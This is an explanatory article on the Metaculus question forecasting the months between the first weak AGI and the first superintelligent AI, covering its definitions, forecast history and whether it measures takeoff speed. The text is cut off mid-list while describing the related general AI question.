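# The Metaculus question on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence

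## What the question asks and how it defines its two endpoints

Since December 2021, forecasters have used the gap question, number 9062 on the forecasting site Metaculus, to estimate how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual work instead of one narrow job. For this question, a weak AGI only has to pass four fairly modest tests, while a superintelligent AI has to match the best humans at everything. The median forecast has mostly been between two and four years. People quote it as an estimate of takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI would go from about human level to far beyond it. Whether it is a good estimate of takeoff speed depends on how the question defines its two endpoints.

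Metaculus is a public benefit corporation whose users forecast topics ranging from elections to gas storage. On a question with a numerical answer, each user spreads probability over a range of values, giving perhaps a 25% chance to anything under ten months and a 50% chance to anything under three years. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a single distribution, called the community prediction. People usually quote its median, the value that the crowd thinks the true answer is equally likely to fall above or below. Metaculus also shows the interquartile range, which runs from the 25th percentile of the distribution to the 75th.

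When the answer becomes known, Metaculus resolves the question, meaning it officially rules on the outcome, and scores each user on how much probability they had put near the truth. Nobody stakes money, so Metaculus is not a prediction market. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the wording doesn't make clear which answer is correct, and the gap question has a real chance of ending that way.

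The question opened on 30 December 2021. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the Metaculus user casens (2021) asked how many months would pass between the creation of a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Forecasters answer on a scale from 0.033 months (about a day) to 600 months (fifty years), and they can put probability beyond either end. Forecasting closes in 2150 and the question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200, but Metaculus can resolve it earlier if both events have happened.

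### What starts the clock

The title has "weak" in brackets and does not explain it. The gap question probably borrows its tests from a separate and much more popular Metaculus question on the date of the first weakly general AI (the weak AGI question). However, the post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, which compares the two questions, expresses uncertainty about which definition of weak AGI applies to the gap question.

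Better evidence comes from an argument about a bet. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Grilo (2025) offered to bet $10,000 that the gap question would not resolve by the end of 2028. In January 2026 a reader, fergusq, objected that the gap question refers to the other question's definition of weak AGI and inherits its defects. Grilo, who had quoted from the gap question at length, defended the bet on other grounds and did not dispute that it refers to that definition. So the borrowed tests are very probably the right ones.

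Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, opened the weak AGI question on 18 January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the wording. One system has to do all of the following:

- Reliably pass a Turing test hard enough to earn the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots. In a Turing test a judge chats by text and tries to tell the machine from a person.
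- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande collection. These are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can assign. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows at once that "it" is the trophy.
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the whole mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. The system may see only images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
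- Learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and name objects while it plays the game. Anthony said the purpose was to rule out a bundle of specialised programs.

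The question is satisfied if somebody demonstrates such a system, or if its developers state credibly and with confidence that an existing system would pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks decide by majority vote. The official date is the day on which someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the verdict comes much later. So if the panel rules that a model already on sale meets the tests, the period in the gap question began with that model's announcement, and some of the months that forecasters are trying to predict have already passed.

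### Which tests AI has passed

On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted a tally of the four tests on X. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), it showed that OpenAI models had passed three of them: GPT-4.5 the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. Only the Atari game remained. Mollick posted about the subject again on 10 March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert, and Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) gives the same tally.

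The tally is too generous under the question's wording, because it credits three different models and the question requires one. That matters little in practice, since a frontier model of late 2026 is far ahead of all three, but the individual entries have problems too. GPT-3 got about 78% on Winogrande in OpenAI's own 2020 results, well short of 90%, though current models should pass easily. For the SAT, Blockchain.News gives the threshold as 75%, but it is the 75th percentile of students, which in 2016 meant a score of 600. No one doubts that current models can score 600, but the question also sets a limit of ten exams in the training data. A model trained on much of the public web has very likely seen more than that, and the leading developers do not publish what their models trained on. A strict panel could reject all current models on this ground, though that would be a perverse way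 to keep the question open.

People disagree most about the Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test) (2023)* argues that it is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, in which someone is trying to make the system fail. Metaculus administrators have likewise read it as a test in which reasonably well-informed judges try to unmask the machine, so fooling casual judges in a short chat would prove little. A model can also fail by behaving as its developer trained it to, since a judge can ask for something that most people would provide but commercial chatbots refuse.

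The Loebner jury can't settle the question either, since the contest last ran in 2019. A separate Metaculus question about the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as ambiguous on 14 March 2025. The weak AGI question can still resolve, because it needs only a test of the same type, but the ruling shows how Metaculus handles a question that depends on an institution that has stopped working.

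The test also requires a system to explore every room in Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with keys, locked doors and many ways to die. A system could beat the first level and still fail this requirement because, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options (2026)*, a player can finish the level after visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms, by collecting three of the four keys and saving two of them until near the end. Some rooms are also dark unless the player finds a torch.

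Language models did very badly at this not long ago. *Exploration with Foundation Models (2025)* tested GPT-4o on seven Atari games that are hard to explore, without training it on them. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, against 4,753 for the human reference. It could identify the goal from the picture (get the key) but could not carry out the moves.

Models have since won much larger games. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, the blogger Kenny (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed NetHack, an unforgiving dungeon game, on 21 September 2026. It took three attempts, and Astra wrote all the software that connected it to the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft (2026)* records another win, by Google's model. Neither result counts towards the Atari test. NetHack waits for the player's next move and Astra played it through a text terminal, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge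 a jump made a fraction of a second late can fail. A program trained only on Atari games would not count either, however well it played, because the same system must also take the SAT.

Still, a 1984 platform game is probably not too hard for AI in December 2026. A likelier explanation is that no laboratory has much reason to run this test under these rules, or to announce that its model would pass. In mid-2026 Metaculus still listed the weak AGI question as open, and its forecasters expected an answer around September 2027.

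### What stops the clock

The question on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence has its own definition of superintelligent AI. Grilo quoted this definition to several readers and, when fergusq mixed up two Metaculus questions, confirmed that it comes from the weak AGI to superintelligence question.

The question defines a superintelligent AI as one that can perform any task humans could perform in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in the relevant field. Examples include top-level e-sports, physical sports, cooking and serving food, psychotherapy, original art, professional software and AI design, and scientific discoveries worthy of a 2021 Nobel prize. The AI may perform these tasks through specialist sub-agents that it designs. For example, a robot that beats professional footballers does not also have to be a brain surgeon, provided the AI can design a brain surgeon as well.

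The AI counts as superintelligent if, for any given task, it either has the ability already or can learn or invent it in less than seven days. Without this allowance, an AI that had not yet learned to cook would not qualify. During those days the AI works in what the definition calls a "non-externally-constrained environment", with internet access and with computing power and other resources like those of other AIs of its time.

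This is a very high bar, and nobody could check it task by task. In another discussion of Grilo's bet, a commenter, Dagon, pointed out that Metaculus would resolve the question according to "widespread media and historical consensus". Dagon argued that such a consensus does not require AI to automate any job, so a bet on the question has little to do with forecasts of automation. Grilo replied by quoting the definition and said that it points strongly towards full automation.

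Grilo is right about the definition, but Dagon's point still holds because it concerns the judges. Journalists and historians will not check a list of human tasks against a seven-day limit. They will call a system superintelligent when it seems so to them, and Metaculus will then have to choose between the consensus and the literal definition. A forecaster who expects Metaculus to follow the consensus should give a shorter gap than one who expects a literal reading, even if the two agree completely about the future of AI.

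### Two hard cases

An AI that outdid every living scientist but could not produce a robot that plays football would not count as superintelligent under the question's wording. The AI must be able to do "any task", and the listed tasks include physical sport. The time being measured would continue until robotics caught up, even if the AI were already making Nobel-level discoveries every month.

The case is harder to judge if the AI can design the robot in an afternoon but the factory needs two months to build it. The definition refers to being capable of designing such sub-agents, which suggests that a sound design is enough. But the seven-day rule refers to having the capacity to do the task, and a design alone can't play football. How much the AI can build in a week also depends on the resources that other AIs have at the time, so the same AI could fail in a world with few robot factories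 and pass in a world with many. In both versions, the media might have settled on the word "superintelligence" long before.

The other case concerns the weak AGI that starts the clock. A chatbot that passes the Turing test, a second model that does the SAT and the Winograd schemas, and a third program that plays Montezuma's Revenge would together meet every numerical threshold. They would not count as a weak AGI, because the "unified" clause is meant to exclude exactly this arrangement. The verdict is less certain if a language model in front passes each task to the right program and talks fluently about the results. That model could explain an SAT answer and describe the game in progress, which is how Anthony illustrated the clause, but the whole system would still be a collection of specialized programs.

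A system could also satisfy the clause without being very general. A developer could fine-tune one large language model (train it further on selected examples) on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would then handle all three, with no separate Atari module, but it might be no better than before at any other game. In the exchange with Grilo, fergusq complained more generally that a system that is clearly not a general intelligence could pass all the tests.

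The two definitions are oddly matched. Weak AGI must be a single integrated system that reaches numerical pass marks on a list of narrow exams. The definition of superintelligence covers all of human activity, allows the AI to delegate to any number of specialists it has designed, and relies on public opinion for a verdict. fergusq pointed out that if nobody could say when the first weak AGI had appeared, Metaculus might have to resolve the gap question as ambiguous even though a superintelligent AI plainly existed. Grilo accepted that this could happen and answered only that no money would then change hands.

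### The older oracle question

The gap question has a predecessor with nearly the same title, Matthew Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, which asks for the time until the first "superintelligent oracle". It opened on 5 May 2020, about twenty months before casens's version. Its scale is shorter, running from about a day to 360 months (thirty years), and it is scheduled to resolve in 2300.

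The important difference is the last word, "oracle," which in writing on AI safety means an AI that answers questions and does not act in the world. An oracle in this sense needs no robots. The AI that outdoes every scientist but cannot field a football player could qualify if its answers were good enough, so the oracle question's endpoint could come years before the gap question's. Both questions are still open, and their medians are not interchangeable.

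## How the forecast has moved since 2021

Every reading of the gap question's median, with one doubtful exception, falls between about 26 and 48 months. The readings show no clear long-run trend. The median was 41 months in 2022 and 28 in mid-2026, but the lowest and highest readings both came between those dates. The table lists each reading with the median date forecast at about the same time for the first weak AGI.

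| Date | Median gap (months) | Interquartile range (months) | Forecasters | Median date of weak AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41 | – | – | – |
| Probably around January 2024 | 25.8 | – | – | April 2026 |
| September–October 2024 | 48 | – | – | April 2028 |
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1–142 | 283 | October 2027 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.15–120 | 320 | – |
| August 2025 | 32.3 | – | 332 | – |
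| 30 October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.46–135 | 332 | October 2027 |
| Early 2026 | 34.5 | 9.37–124 | 339 | – |
| July 2026 | 28.1 | 8.45–117 | 357 | September 2027 |

The 2022 figure comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that superintelligence would arrive "41 months after" AGI. The line appears in *Superintelligence*, an index to his blog Astral Codex Ten.

The 25.8-month figure circulated on the forum LessWrong, and its date has to be inferred from other forecasts in the same post. The post gave April 2026 for the first weak AGI and January 2031 for the first general AI, which has its own Metaculus question (number 5121) with harder tests that include robotics. In March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported general AI as about ten years off, or roughly 2033, so the post was probably written after that. It was probably written before autumn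 2024, because by then the weak AGI date had slipped to 2028. January 2024 is a good guess.

The doubtful exception is a figure of about ten months from *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A participant was puzzled that Metaculus forecast general AI only for 2038, eleven years after weak AGI, but superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. The remark very likely dates from the winter of 2022–23, because the median forecast for general AI was 2040 at the end of October 2022 and near 2033 when Leong wrote.

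The participant did not say which question the ten months came from. The oracle question is the more likely source, because its median was less than half the gap question's in autumn 2024. If the figure came from the gap question, that question's median fell by three quarters from Alexander's 41 months and then more than doubled in about a year.

The record is more reliable from autumn 2024, when Metaculus displayed a median of 48 months beside the user uganda's question *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*. By mid-November, casens's question had 283 forecasters and a median of 42.2 months. The median had fallen below 30 months by July 2025 but was back at 32.3 in August, according to *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that collects questions on the subject. It rose slightly to 34.5 early in 2026 and then fell again.

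The Metaculus median was 28.1 months in July 2026. The same figure also appears with an October 2026 date, but the weak AGI figures next to it match July's, including the number of comments, so July is the safer date. That is before GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win in September, and forecasters may well have changed their estimates since.

### How wide the forecast is

The crowd's median forecast is 28.1 months, a bit over two years, but the uncertainty is large. The interquartile range runs from 8.45 months to 117 months (nearly ten years), so the upper end is about fourteen times the lower.

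The quartiles also give a rough probability for any other range. The forecast covers gaps from a day to several decades, so it makes sense to interpolate on a logarithmic scale, where one month to ten is the same distance as ten to a hundred. On that scale, twelve months lies 29% of the way from the lower quartile to the median, so the chance of a gap under one year is 25% plus 29% of the next 25%, or about 32%. The same method gives the rest of this table. These are rough calculations from the published quartiles, not figures from Metaculus.

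| Length of the gap | Approximate probability, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 14% |
| 2 to 4 years | 13% |
| 4 to 10 years | 16% |
| Over 10 years | 25% |

The crowd gives only about a one-in-eight chance that the gap will be between two and four years, even though its median has nearly always been in that range. The true probability may be somewhat higher, because the real curve probably bulges around the median and interpolation flattens the bulge. But the crowd still considers a gap of under one year far more likely than one of two to four years.

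In July 2025, forecasters on casens's question gave a 12.1% probability to a gap of more than fifty years. Part of that may reflect the view that superintelligent AI will never arrive, since the question has no separate option for it. They gave 1.2% to a gap of less than about a day, which would cover a case in which the first system to count as a weak AGI is already superintelligent.

The long tail puts the mean of the July 2025 forecast far above its median. The twelve per cent of the probability at fifty years or more adds at least 73 months to the mean. Even if the rest of the forecast sits at the shortest gap each quartile allows, the mean is about 98 months. The mean gap was therefore over eight years, while the median was two and a half. Anyone who wants an "expected" gap has to specify whether it is the mean or the median.

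The crowd has not become noticeably more certain. The upper quartile of its forecast was 12 times the lower quartile in November 2024, 15 times in July 2025 and 14 times in July 2026. The median fell by a year between November 2024 and July 2025, but the probability of a gap longer than fifty years rose slightly, from 10.7% to 12.1%.

### The oracle question's forecast

In the older oracle question, the interval ends with an AI that only has to answer questions. The oracle question's median has risen while the gap question's has fallen, and by early 2026 the two medians were close together.

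| Date | Oracle median (months) | Oracle interquartile range (months) | Gap median (months) | Oracle median as a share of the gap median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | 20.8 | – | 48 | 43% |
| November 2024 | 19.7 | 4.47–119 | 42.2 | 47% |
| February 2025 | 19.1 | 4.99–97.8 | – | – |
| 28 October 2025 | 22.4 | 5.02–159 | 32.6 | 69% |
| Early 2026 | 28.8 | – | 34.5 | 83% |

The Metaculus user Haifisch asked, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* Most forecasters expected the oracle to arrive first, and the community prediction was 77% in autumn 2024.

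The convergence may mean that forecasters now expect AI to gain physical skills soon after it gives superhuman answers. If an AI can design a good robot and find someone to build it, the time between the two endpoints might be short. However, there is little evidence that forecasters have changed their minds in this way.

The oracle question gets very little traffic. Barnett's question had 231 forecasters in November 2024, 233 by February 2025 and 240 by late October. Between February and October, the upper quartile jumped from 97.8 to 159 months, which a few newcomers or a few revised forecasts could have caused. The oracle forecast is also even wider than the gap forecast, with an upper quartile 32 times the lower in October 2025, so a small shift in opinion can move its median a long way.

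By July 2026 the gap question's median was 28.1 months, just below the oracle question's last known value of 28.8. Unless the oracle median has also fallen, the crowd now expects the harder milestone slightly sooner than the easier one.

### The gap and the date of weak AGI

In the summer of 2026, forecasters suddenly began to expect weak AGI sooner. On 20 June, the median forecast on Metaculus was 23 June 2028. By late July it was 3 September 2027, almost ten months earlier. The upper quartile moved much further, from March 2032 to November 2029. Users posted 65 comments on the weak AGI question in those five weeks, more than in the previous eight months.

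The general AI median also moved, from February 2033 to November 2030, which suggests that forecasters changed their view of AI progress broadly. If they had only decided that somebody would soon run the Atari test, they would have had little reason to change the general AI date.

The forecast for the gap question moved much less. Its median fell by about a fifth, from 34.5 months in early 2026 to 28.1 in July. There is no reading from June, so the fall could have happened at any point in the first half of the year. It was also small relative to the width of the forecast. By the same interpolation as before, the chance of a gap under 28.1 months was 46% in the early-2026 forecast and 50% in July.

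The contrast between the two questions depends partly on the starting date. In late October 2025 the median on Anthony's weak AGI question was 17 October 2027. It slipped to mid-2028 over the following months and then moved back, for a net change of only six weeks by July 2026. Over the same period, the forecast gap between weak AGI and superintelligence shortened by nearly five months.

The same thing happened a year earlier. From November 2024 to October 2025, the weak AGI date stayed at about the start of October 2027, while the gap fell from 42.2 months to 32.8. Something other than the date clearly affects the gap.

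It is also unclear which way the gap should move when the forecast date for weak AGI moves earlier. If forecasters had kept their date for superintelligent AI fixed, moving weak AGI ten months earlier would have lengthened the gap by ten months. The gap shrank, so the implied date of superintelligent AI moved earlier too. Adding the median gap to the median date for weak AGI gives roughly July 2030 for the October 2025 forecasts and January 2030 for the July 2026 forecasts. These dates are approximate because the median of a sum does not generally equal the sum of the medians.

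The forecast may have moved slowly partly because people neglected the question. Few people return to a question that may not resolve for decades, and an old forecast stays in the pool until its owner changes it. casens's question had 49 comments in late October 2025 and 51 the following July, so the burst of discussion about weak AGI mostly took place elsewhere. By then, about 1,800 people had forecast the weak AGI date, five times as many as had forecast the gap. Many of those who changed their minds about the date had probably never forecast the gap.

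New forecasters could also explain the drop in the median. Eighteen people joined the gap question between early 2026 and July. If all eighteen had been certain the gap would be under 28.1 months, nobody else had changed a forecast, and everyone had counted equally, the probability below 28.1 months would have risen from 46% to 49%, just short of the 50% needed to bring the median down to that level. But Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, so the newcomers could still have caused the drop. Existing users could equally have caused it by revising their forecasts.

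New forecasters can't explain all of the movement, though. Between August and the end of October 2025, the median rose by only half a month, from 32.3 to 32.8 months, while the number of forecasters stayed at 332. Either existing forecasters revised their forecasts or Metaculus's weighting shifted as older forecasts aged.

Finally, forecasters may believe that the gap depends little on when weak AGI arrives. Someone who expects robots and factories to be the slow part might give the same number of months whether weak AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028. The public figures are compatible with this view, but they would look much the same if most forecasters had not returned to update their forecasts. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the forecast histories of people who answered both questions, which would show whether they kept the gap the same when they changed the date. Metaculus's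 public pages show only the combined distribution and the number of forecasters.

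## Whether the gap measures takeoff speed

Takeoff speed matters because it determines how much warning people would get. Scott Alexander explained why in an April 2022 post about a debate between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (the passage is reproduced on his blog's index page *Superintelligence*). In a slow takeoff, people can see the danger coming, test systems slightly below human level, watch how those systems respond and bring in governments, so they don't have to get everything right in advance. The drawback is that many companies and states share control, and the outcome depends on ordinary politics and competition. In a fast takeoff, researchers have to work out how to control a dangerous AI before they have one to experiment on, and a single developer may end up in charge. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has more reason to work on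 policy and less reason to perfect every technical detail beforehand.

Researchers measure takeoff between different points. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy covers an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson thought people disagreed more about this period than about what follows it. His median estimate for its length was three years, and he expected superintelligence less than a year after the first AI that could do essentially all cognitive tasks. The gap question is closest to Bostrom's definition, so his is the one to test it against.

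The length of the gap also doesn't show how progress is distributed within it. Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's view with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes all of society. If most of the visible change came in the last few months of a two-year gap, people would have much less than two years of useful warning.

### How people have used the forecast

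Alexander has cited Metaculus on this subject at least twice. In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, he argued against worrying about falling birth rates, partly because AI or genetic engineering will probably have transformed the world by 2100. He gave a 5–10% chance that neither would, and cited the Metaculus forecasts of AGI in 2029 and superintelligence 41 months later in support. His argument hardly depends on the gap, because if AGI did arrive in 2029, superintelligence could take another seventy years and still come before 2100.

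Alexander relied more heavily on the forecast in his 2023 post on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Alexander wanted to know what the participants believed about superintelligence, but the organisers had not asked them, so he used the Metaculus forecast instead. He summarised it as putting superintelligence "very shortly after human-level intelligence", and admitted that he didn't know whether the tournament's superforecasters agreed.

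That summary treats weak AGI as human-level intelligence. It also uses "very shortly" for a period that the crowd has usually put at two to four years, with a substantial chance of a decade or more. The phrase is fair on the scale of a century, but it would mislead a regulator who wanted to know how much time there would be to react.

### What the inference requires

To get from the crowd's forecast to a takeoff speed, four things have to be true:

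1. Weak AGI marks roughly human-level AI.
2. Superintelligent AI, as the question words it, marks what people mean by superintelligence.
3. Forecasters answer the question as worded.
4. The crowd is informative on a question like this.

The conclusion is that takeoff would probably take a few years. Even if all four premises are true, "probably" is too strong, because the crowd's forecast is so spread out that only about an eighth of the probability falls between two and four years. The premises would support only a median of a few years. The first two premises can be tested against the question's wording alone.

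### Is weak AGI human-level?

An AI could pass all four weak AGI tests well before it could do most people's jobs. The tests cover chat, pronoun puzzles, school mathematics and one Atari game, and none resembles a months-long project. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander wrote that AI is in a certain sense already "smart" enough for most knowledge work, but falls short because it gets confused, hallucinates, and lacks initiative and awareness of its situation. A system with all these faults could still do well on an SAT paper.

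Alexander's median date for an AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs was 2034. A month later, the Metaculus crowd's median for weak AGI was September 2027. The dates are roughly seven years apart, but they come from different forecasters, so nobody estimated that difference directly. If both are about right, the period the question measures starts years before AI reaches human level and is longer than the takeoff Bostrom described.

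Whether the crowd expects a faster takeoff than Davidson depends on how capable weak AGI is. If it is about as capable as his 20% system, his estimates put superintelligence three to four years away, and the crowd's July 2026 median of 28.1 months is faster than he expected. If it is as capable as his 100% system, his estimates put superintelligence less than a year away, and the crowd's median is more than twice as long as his. The four tests can't determine which comparison is right, so the crowd could be more bullish than Davidson or much more cautious.

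The bias could also run the other way, because the gap will leave out part of the takeoff if AI can already do most office work when the measurement starts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which is within months of the crowd's date for weak AGI. Weak AGI may also come late if nobody bothers to run the Atari test. When casens opened the question in 2021, it was reasonable to assume that weak AGI would come well before human-level AI. That order is still more likely, but much less certain.

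### Is superintelligent AI superintelligence?

AI Myths' *superintelligence is coming soon* quotes Bostrom as reserving the word "superintelligence" for minds that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in a wide range of general mental abilities. The gap question accepts an AI that only equals the best humans, so it understates the time to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

Alexander's forecasts give some idea of how much too short the gap is. His median was four years from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. From the same start, his median was ten years to what he calls "Bostromian" superintelligence, an AI that, with its own labs and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year. The six-year difference probably overstates the problem, because a century of progress in a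 year is stricter than Bostrom's definition.

Two details bring the question's standard closer to Bostrom's. He counted an AI as outperforming people if it did so through speed or by combining many smaller intelligences, so an AI no cleverer than the best physicist could meet his standard by running as thousands of fast copies. The question also allows the AI less than seven days to learn any task it can't yet do. No human can become a top surgeon in a week, so an AI that barely met the question's standard would learn far faster than any person.

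The physical tasks have the opposite effect if the question requires working robots and not just designs, because the wait for the robots makes the gap longer. Bostrom's definition covers only thinking, whereas the gap question includes professional sport and serving food. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, point out that developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better hardware design takes substantial time to produce at scale. They were writing about the hardware that runs AI, but robots also take time to produce at scale.

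### Whether the biases cancel

The early start and the physical skill requirement make the gap longer than takeoff, while the modest intellectual standard makes it shorter. These effects could cancel out in the median forecast, but only by luck, since nobody chose the definitions to balance each other.

The two effects are even less likely to cancel at the extremes. Suppose AI goes from human level to far beyond it in six months. Stopping early removes a few months at most, while waiting for robots could add a year or more, so the gap overstates how long takeoff lasted. If AI instead matches the best humans and then improves slowly for fifteen years, robots have time to catch up, and the gap ends early and leaves out most of those years. The gap would therefore differ less between a fast takeoff and a slow one than the takeoffs themselves do, which makes it a poor way to tell them apart.

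A very short gap would be better evidence of takeoff speed than one of average length. If AI went from weak AGI to matching the best humans at everything, including sport, in under a year, then progress through the human range must have been very fast, unless the date for weak AGI was late because nobody had run the Atari test.

One defence of the question is that forecasters need endpoints somebody can check, and "human-level AI" is not one. Davidson wrote that he knew of no very principled way to choose his two endpoints and called his 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. He considered using economic growth, such as the time it takes annual growth to rise from 5% to 30%. That would be easy to measure, but bottlenecks could keep explosive improvements in AI from showing up in the economy. He settled on the share of tasks AI could automate, which is more relevant but much harder to measure.

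This is a good defence of the starting point, because a laboratory could run Anthony's four tests in a few weeks, though they may be a strange way to define general intelligence. It doesn't justify the other endpoint, which nobody could check task by task. It also doesn't show that the gap measures takeoff speed, since a sensible compromise for a forecasting site can still be a bad measure of it.

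### How other forecasts compare

Other forecasters have estimated similar periods, but hardly any two use the same endpoints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains about this and lists half a dozen things people mean when they discuss AI timelines.

Some of the best-known estimates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland started their estimates from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and more cheaply. That December, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland started from a similar milestone, the "automated coder", which can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. The table lists these estimates with the other forecasts.

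| Forecast | Start | End | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap question, July 2026 | One system passes four tests | AI matches the best humans at any task, including physical ones | Median 2.3 years; middle half 0.7 to 9.8 years |
| Davidson for Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI does about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a professional | AI very significantly surpasses humans at about 100% of cognitive tasks | 1 to 12 months |
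| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Median about 1 year; 80% interval from 3 months to over 70 years |
| Lifland for AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30% chance of under 1 year; 60% chance of under 3 years |
| Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | Quartiles of 1, 4 and 10 years |
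| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Date of the forecast | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

In 2023, Alexander quoted Davidson's report as giving a range of 1 to 12 months, but another copy of the report has "less than a year". Davidson's main reason for such a short estimate was that AI able to do all cognitive work would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, when the efficiency of that software was already doubling about once a year.

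For each step toward superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then simulated how much AI would speed up the work. They thought people would need about 95 years for the last step, from an AI vastly better than any human researcher to full superintelligence. But they expected AI to make research 250 times faster at the start of that step and 2,000 times faster by the end, which cuts the 95 years to about five months. They assumed no increase in training compute, and they have since said the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

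In both cases the speed comes from AI doing AI research, which a system doesn't have to do to count as weak AGI. It could pass the SAT and finish Montezuma's Revenge without speeding up research at all, so these arguments give no reason to expect superintelligence within a year of weak AGI. They are also compatible with the crowd's median of 28 months. If reaching human level took the first 16 months, the remaining year would fit Davidson's estimate.

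The November 2026 forecast followed a report by the evaluator METR, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the probability of that at somewhat under 50%. Although these forecasts are for dates rather than gaps, they leave little time between automating AI research and automating all office work. The crowd's July forecast came too early to account for any of this.

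Alexander's median forecast for the gap is four years, compared with the crowd's 2.3. His gap starts later, because doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs is much harder than passing four tests, so it should be shorter than the crowd's if both end at the same point.

This doesn't prove that he expects a slower takeoff, because the two forecasts have different endpoints. His AI has to be obviously smarter than the top geniuses, while the gap question only requires an AI to match them. But his AI can fall short in a tenth of fields, and his examples of fields are physics and music, not football. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks from the medians. On the rough interpolation used earlier, the crowd gave about a 59% chance to a gap of under four years, and Alexander gave 50%. His quartiles are close to the crowd's from November 2024, which were about 1, 3.5 and 12 years on casens's question.

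Alexander starts from something much closer to human level than weak AGI and still forecasts a longer period than the crowd's median. This undermines the argument that the real takeoff must be shorter than that median because weak AGI comes early.

Alexander and the crowd differ far more about dates. His medians add up to genius-level AI in about 2038, while the crowd's put superintelligent AI around January 2030. Most of the eight-year difference comes before the start of the interval Alexander measures.

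## Whether the crowd's answer is consistent and can be trusted

In July 2026, adding the median gap to the median date for weak AGI put superintelligent AI at about January 2030. Metaculus's median date for the first general AI was ten months later, in November 2030. These forecasts seem to contradict each other, because a superintelligent AI should be able to do everything a general AI can.

People noticed this discrepancy years ago, when it was bigger. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* subtracted the weak AGI date of April 2026 from the general AI date of January 2031 and got about 57 months, while the gap question's median at the time was 25.8 months. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about 80,000 Hours, the mismatch was eleven years against about ten months. Someone replied there that the inconsistency remained even though others had pointed it out at least twice.

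### Why superintelligence should not come first

The general AI question opened in August 2020, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). It requires one unified system to do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the machine with difficult questions.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robotic hardware.
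- Average at least 90% across all the subjects in a large question-and-answer test compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
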